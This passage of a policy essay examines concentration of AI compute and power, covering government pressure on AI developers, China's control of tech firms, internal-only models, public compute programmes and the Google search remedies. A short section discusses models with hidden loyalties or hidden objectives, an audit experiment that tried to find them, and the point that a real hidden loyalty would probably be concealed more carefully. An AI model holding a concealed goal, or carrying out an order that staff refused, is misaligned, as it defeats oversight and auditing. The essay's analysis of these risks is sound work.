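Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March while the case continued, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related order. The contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the company could afford to lose it. Losing customers that also supply the Pentagon could have cost much more. Even so, the company completed its record share sale in November.

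The Pentagon still had access to AI after the refusal. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours and said it contained similar limits. When several developers have comparable models, a government can turn to another supplier, so no single company can veto its use of AI. If only one company had a usable model, its decision to refuse or cooperate would matter far more.

Informal requests are the hardest form of pressure to judge. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared that China would steal it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says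 the agency also wanted to limit any further research to a small team that worked closely with it.

It is unclear whether all the companies complied with the reported NSA request for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December. Three days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

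VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the cooperation over encryption. Officials could reach most of the relevant research by talking to three companies, which supports the argument that concentration makes AI easier to govern. But outsiders can't check whether a secret request was justified, and a company that wants to resist has no published order to challenge in court.

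### How Beijing directs its technology firms

The Chinese government has more ways to control a company, and the courts rarely stop it. Communist Party committees operate inside large private firms. State investors have also bought small stakes that come with special rights. In 2021, for example, they bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board. A 2017 law requires all organisations to assist state intelligence work, and the data laws of 2021 added powers to inspect and punish companies that mishandle data.

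Even so, Chinese firms have sometimes refused to share data with the state. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent would not give their customers' loan records to a credit agency backed by the central bank. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, criticised financial regulators in a speech. The next month, regulators halted Ant's share sale, which would have raised at least $34 billion, two days before trading was due to start. Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in April 2021, and that September Ant's consumer credit service said it was sharing customers' records with the central bank.

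Didi, a ride-hailing company, sold shares in New York in June 2021 although Chinese regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days they ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi later left the New York exchange and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

The government also needs these companies. It eased the campaign as the economy slowed, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. Companies can therefore bargain with Beijing, but mostly in private, and no court could protect them if they lose.

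Anthropic and Ant both angered their governments. Anthropic could sue, argue its case in public and still sell shares, while Ant lost its share sale and Ma gave up control of the company. The cases suggest that concentrated compute is more dangerous where the government can punish a company without having to justify it, though two cases can't establish a general rule, and Ant was a financial company with real risks to regulate. In the US, the greater worry may be companies and officials who agree with each other, since neither then has a reason to go to court.

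### Models that stay inside the company

Access to the most powerful AI models is already partly exclusive. Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

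Keeping a model internal makes it harder for criminals to misuse and for rivals to distil. It also widens the gap between the developer and everyone else. Mozilla found that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a company that keeps a model to itself for six months can complete tasks about twice as long as its customers can. If its models sped up research enough to halve the doubling time, its tasks would be about 4.5 times as long.

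Withholding a model also reduces outside scrutiny, because researchers, journalists and customers find many of a released model's faults. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company is also responsible for its own use of models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

One compromise under discussion would have the developer keep a model internal but let outsiders benefit from its work through business and scientific products. That would spread the benefits more widely than the power, because the developer would still choose which problems the model worked on. Giving outside bodies access to internal models would be a better check, and the NSA apparently has some access already. But the NSA is a single intelligence agency that answers to the president, and Davidson and his co-authors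 had in mind a group of independent bodies.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

When only a few companies lead, they can coordinate more easily, for good or ill. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for the industry to slow AI development for the sake of safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that customers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. By early October, the court had not yet allowed the four to represent other subscribers, according to Levine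 (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*.

US competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict competition unreasonably, but lets them reach the same decision independently. The case may therefore depend on whether a series of public statements amounts to an agreement. The subscribers also cite a statement that senior employees of several developers signed in July, which described the pressure not to slow down alone. The statement supports their argument that the companies wanted to act together, but also the companies' likely defence that competition was making AI less safe.

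Amodei had recognised the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work did not have to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. If a government set the pace itself through a public rule, the companies would not need a private agreement and the legal problem would not arise.

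### What would count as evidence?

Supporters of compute governance would have a strong case if a regulator used chip or power records to find and stop a forbidden training run. The NSA's reported interventions are weaker evidence, because the agency learned about the cryptography work from the companies. Supporters should change their minds if someone trained a dangerous model on a small or hidden cluster, or if inspectors repeatedly missed forbidden runs in planned tests.

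A leader using AI to carry out an order that human staff had refused would most clearly confirm fears of abuse. A hidden loyalty in a model already in use would also be strong evidence. People who fear abuse should worry less if outside bodies could routinely test internal models, publish the results and stop the models from being used, and if leaders obeyed court rulings against them.

Researchers can already test some of the safeguards. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed. Auditors may therefore need much more access than developers usually give outsiders. Someone who gave a model a real hidden loyalty would also probably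 try harder to conceal it than the researchers did.

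## What has been done to widen access, and how much has it changed?

Auditing a large model requires permission and chips, and building an alternative requires far more chips. Universities and smaller countries have few chips. Governments have responded by buying computing power for public use and by making some companies share data.

### How large is the gap?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 alone and five with universities, while universities built one alone. US organisations had a part in 50 of the models, Chinese ones in 30, South Korean ones in five, and British, French and Canadian ones in one each. Epoch AI decides which models count as notable, partly by how advanced or widely cited they are, so the list doesn't include every model from that year.

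*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Even if all four chips were H100s running continuously at 35% of their rated speed, they would need about 75 years to repeat the training run behind DeepSeek's V3, and 11,500 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some universities are better equipped. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, though many were older models.

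Academics can still do influential work with few GPUs. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that only 11.7% of the 2025 language-processing papers that reported their GPU count used nine or more. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that work from institutions with more computing power tends to be cited more, but that some highly cited papers come from institutions with much less. Rich institutions have other advantages too, so computing power may not explain the difference. The shortage mostly keeps academics from studying certain questions, such as how a model's behaviour changes during a very large training run.

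### What have public programmes bought?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest an average of at least $180 billion each in 2026. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to spend each public budget at a rate of $180 billion a year.

| Programme | Budget | H100-equivalents | Time for one hyperscaler to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research resource, operations centre | $35 million | about 5,000 in the pilot | under 2 hours |
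| US Genesis Mission, 2026 research call | $293 million | varies by project | 14 hours |
| UK, Isambard-AI | £225 million (about $300 million) | 5,448 | 15 hours |
| EU, JUPITER supercomputer | €500 million (about $580 million) | about 24,000 | 28 hours |
| IndiaAI Mission | about $1.2 billion over five years | up to 38,000 | 2.4 days |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | €20 billion (about $23 billion) | up to 1.25 million | 47 days |

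The chips in the table, excluding the planned gigafactories, come to about 0.4% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. The table omits other public supercomputers, many of which mainly run scientific simulations.

The United States began piloting the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. US researchers and teachers apply with a project to use chips, cloud credits and data contributed by government agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. According to Allen and Taufer, the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion for NAIRR over six years.

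Free computing doesn't reach everyone equally, because applying takes time and technical help. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on the foundation's shared national machines. The Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme for using AI in science, opened a $293 million funding call in March 2026 with a first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer think this short window may favour institutions with established teams.

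The department's hardware plans are much bigger. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in the project, so it would expand public research but leave the government dependent on large companies.

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is the largest supercomputer in Britain's AI Research Resource and has been fully open since July 2025. Academics and small companies can apply to use it. The government plans to expand the resource 20-fold by 2030, to roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents. Google already owned about 45 times that planned total at the end of 2025.

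**European Union.** The EU has selected 19 "AI factories", which offer start-ups, small companies and researchers time on a supercomputer and help using it. The JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, which opened in September 2025, supports one of them. The EU also wants up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, with private investors sharing the cost. EU governments approved the legal basis for the gigafactories in January 2026, but sites of this size usually take at least a year to build, so they are unlikely to provide any compute before 2027. All five would together have about as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

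The Indian government pays part of the cost when start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent chips from approved private providers. They pay less than $1 an hour, about half the usual rate for an H100. One start-up, Sarvam AI, was promised 4,096 H100s for six months and released a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026. That many chips could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, nearly seven times what DeepSeek used for V3.

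Several other countries have machines about the size of Isambard-AI. Japan's ABCI 3.0, for example, has 6,128 Nvidia H200s (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*).

### What can a public cluster do?

A team with sole use of Isambard-AI could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about three weeks, but a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than eight years. Many projects share the machine, so most of them run experiments, adapt existing models or train small ones.

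Audits need much less computation. Suppose auditors test a model on 100,000 tasks and it writes 50,000 tokens for each. At the speed DeepSeek reported for its own models, one server with eight chips could produce the 5 billion tokens in about four days, for roughly $1,500. Auditing a model that needed ten times as much computation would cost about $15,000. For closed models, getting permission and enough access is a bigger obstacle than paying for the chips.

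Public programmes have therefore made research and modest national models more affordable, but they have hardly changed who can build a frontier model.

### What does Google have to share?

In August 2024, US District Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising through exclusive distribution agreements. These brought Google more searches, which gave it more data for improving its results. Mehta's reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) is that Google should not keep this benefit of its illegal conduct to itself. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025), which he entered in December 2025, requires Google to provide:

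- **Index data.** Competitors get a list of the web pages in Google's index, with each page's address, spam score, and the times Google first saw and last visited it. The list does not include the text of the pages.
- **User data.** Google must share the data behind two of its systems for ranking results, GLUE and RankEmbed, at least twice. This includes records of what people searched for and clicked.
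- **Search results.** Competitors can buy Google's results for five years. In the first year they can use them for up to 40% of their US searches, and the limit then falls.

Google can charge only the marginal cost of supplying the index and user data. It keeps its algorithms and advertising data.

To qualify, a company must meet security standards, accept audits, show a plan to compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to US national security. It has to requalify every year, and it can't sell or pass on the data without permission. AI companies are eligible because chatbots answer many of the same questions as search engines. Mehta expected OpenAI, like Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, to requalify without difficulty.

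### Why did the judge stop short of a break-up?

The US government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. Judge Mehta refused because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions and a remedy needs supporting evidence. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, since losing the payments could badly hurt browser developers and phone makers.

Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that such remedies are too weak for the offence. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. In September 2026 another judge declined to break up Google's advertising technology business after finding a separate violation. US enforcers have now failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

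### Has the order changed anything yet?

Data sharing has been slow to start. In May 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) said access was likely to begin no earlier than late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027. Once the government decides what privacy protections are needed, Google has up to six months to build them. Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat On Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026) reports that Mehta refused in May to pause the data sharing during the appeal, partly because any transfer was still far off.

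In August, the two sides' *Joint Status Report* (2026) was still dealing with legal protection for the oversight committee's staff and where they could work afterwards. Google later complained that the enforcers' proposed measures went beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the monopoly finding overturned, arguing that it competed on merit (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The US government wants the appeals court to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). State enforcers say that without such a ban, Google can use the profits of its illegal conduct to buy future default positions (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).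 The US government and Google asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

Even a completed transfer may have a limited effect. The Knight-Georgetown Institute estimates that Google's index is at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's, and worries that Mehta narrowed the data sharing too much for it to work. Sharma (2026) argues in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that the remedies could succeed even if Google remains the market leader. That standard is more realistic than requiring Google's market share to fall, because the field experiment on search data suggested that few users would switch.

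### Europe's data rules and a public archive

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets duties for the largest platforms without first requiring proof that they broke competition law. Since March 2024, Google has had to offer rival search engines fair terms under the Act for access to anonymised data on rankings, searches, clicks and views. DuckDuckGo complained that Google's privacy filter removed about 99% of search queries from the data, including the rare ones that small search engines most need. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share and whether chatbot providers qualify for the data.

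Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let users of connected products, such as cars and factory machines, get the data these products generate and pass it to another company, though not to the platforms that the Digital Markets Act regulates. This could help a small company build specialised AI, but it would do little for someone training a general-purpose model.

The Protein Data Bank shows that shared data can help academics catch up with a large technology firm. Scientists around the world have deposited protein structures in this free archive since 1971, and repeating their experiments would cost billions of dollars. Google DeepMind used the archive to train AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein structures with high accuracy in a 2020 competition. About seven months later, academics at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to that accuracy using the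 same archive. Both models needed far less compute than a frontier language model, so the example applies best to narrow scientific systems.

### Should clouds and AI developers be separate?

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed separating some layers of the AI industry, so that a cloud company could not own or control an AI developer. The cloud company would then have no investment of its own to favour, and it would not have an investor's access to confidential information.

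The best objection to banning cloud companies from investing in AI developers is that their money helped OpenAI and Anthropic reach the frontier, so a ban could protect today's leaders from the next newcomer. Supporters can reply that cloud companies could still sign long contracts with developers they don't own, and that developers can raise money elsewhere, though Anthropic went public only after it had a leading model. A narrower ban on exclusive contracts and on sharing confidential information would remove much of the danger without cutting off investment. Fully separating cloud companies from AI developers would probably need a new law, because US judges have been reluctant to order break-ups.

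### Would equal treatment help small customers?

A non-discrimination rule would require a cloud company to offer similar customers similar prices, terms and places in the queue, without changing who owns the company. Regulators could also compare those terms with what the company charges its own AI laboratory. Railways and telephone companies have long had similar duties.

Equal terms don't increase the number of chips, however. A start-up that needs 100 chips for a month is also not similar to a developer that commits to 100,000 for five years, so a cloud company could obey the rule and still sell nearly everything to its largest customers. A regulator could respond by reserving some capacity for small, short contracts. One percent of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025 would be about 50,000 H100-equivalents, nine times as much as Isambard-AI has. The cloud company would lose some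 revenue, and someone would have to decide who gets the reserved chips, but small customers would gain more than from equal terms alone.

From January 2027, the Data Act bans cloud companies in the EU from charging customers for switching to another provider. This makes it cheaper to leave a provider, but it doesn't make chips easier to find at the next one.

### Could countries build a cluster together?

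Some researchers want an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. Members would share the cost of a computing cluster and decide together who could use it. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, so 20 countries splitting it equally would pay roughly $2 billion each. CERN's annual budget is about $1.5 billion, which a large hyperscaler spends in three days.

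Negotiations are a serious weakness of this plan. Governments might spend years arguing over the site, the contracts and each member's share, while developers typically stop using a chip for frontier training about four years after its release. Members would also still depend on TSMC and, in most cases, on chips designed in the US. They could start faster by jointly renting space in existing data centres. A shared cluster for science and for testing models could be useful well below frontier scale, whereas a project meant to compete with OpenAI would have to keep buying new chips.

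### Does wider access also spread danger?

Widening access to powerful AI lets more people use it to attack computer systems or design weapons. Public research clusters seem to add little to this risk, because their operators know who the users are and can refuse a project or stop a job. A user might secretly remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but that takes so little compute that the same person could do it on a few rented chips. Keeping universities short of chips would prevent little misuse and leave fewer people able to find faults in companies' models.

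A joint frontier laboratory would be riskier because it could build a model with dangerous abilities that no open-weight model yet has. It would also give spies another target, and the leading companies might respond by moving faster. Supporters can argue that a laboratory with several governments on its board would be harder for one leader to misuse. Such a board would protect against misuse from inside but not against theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the model.
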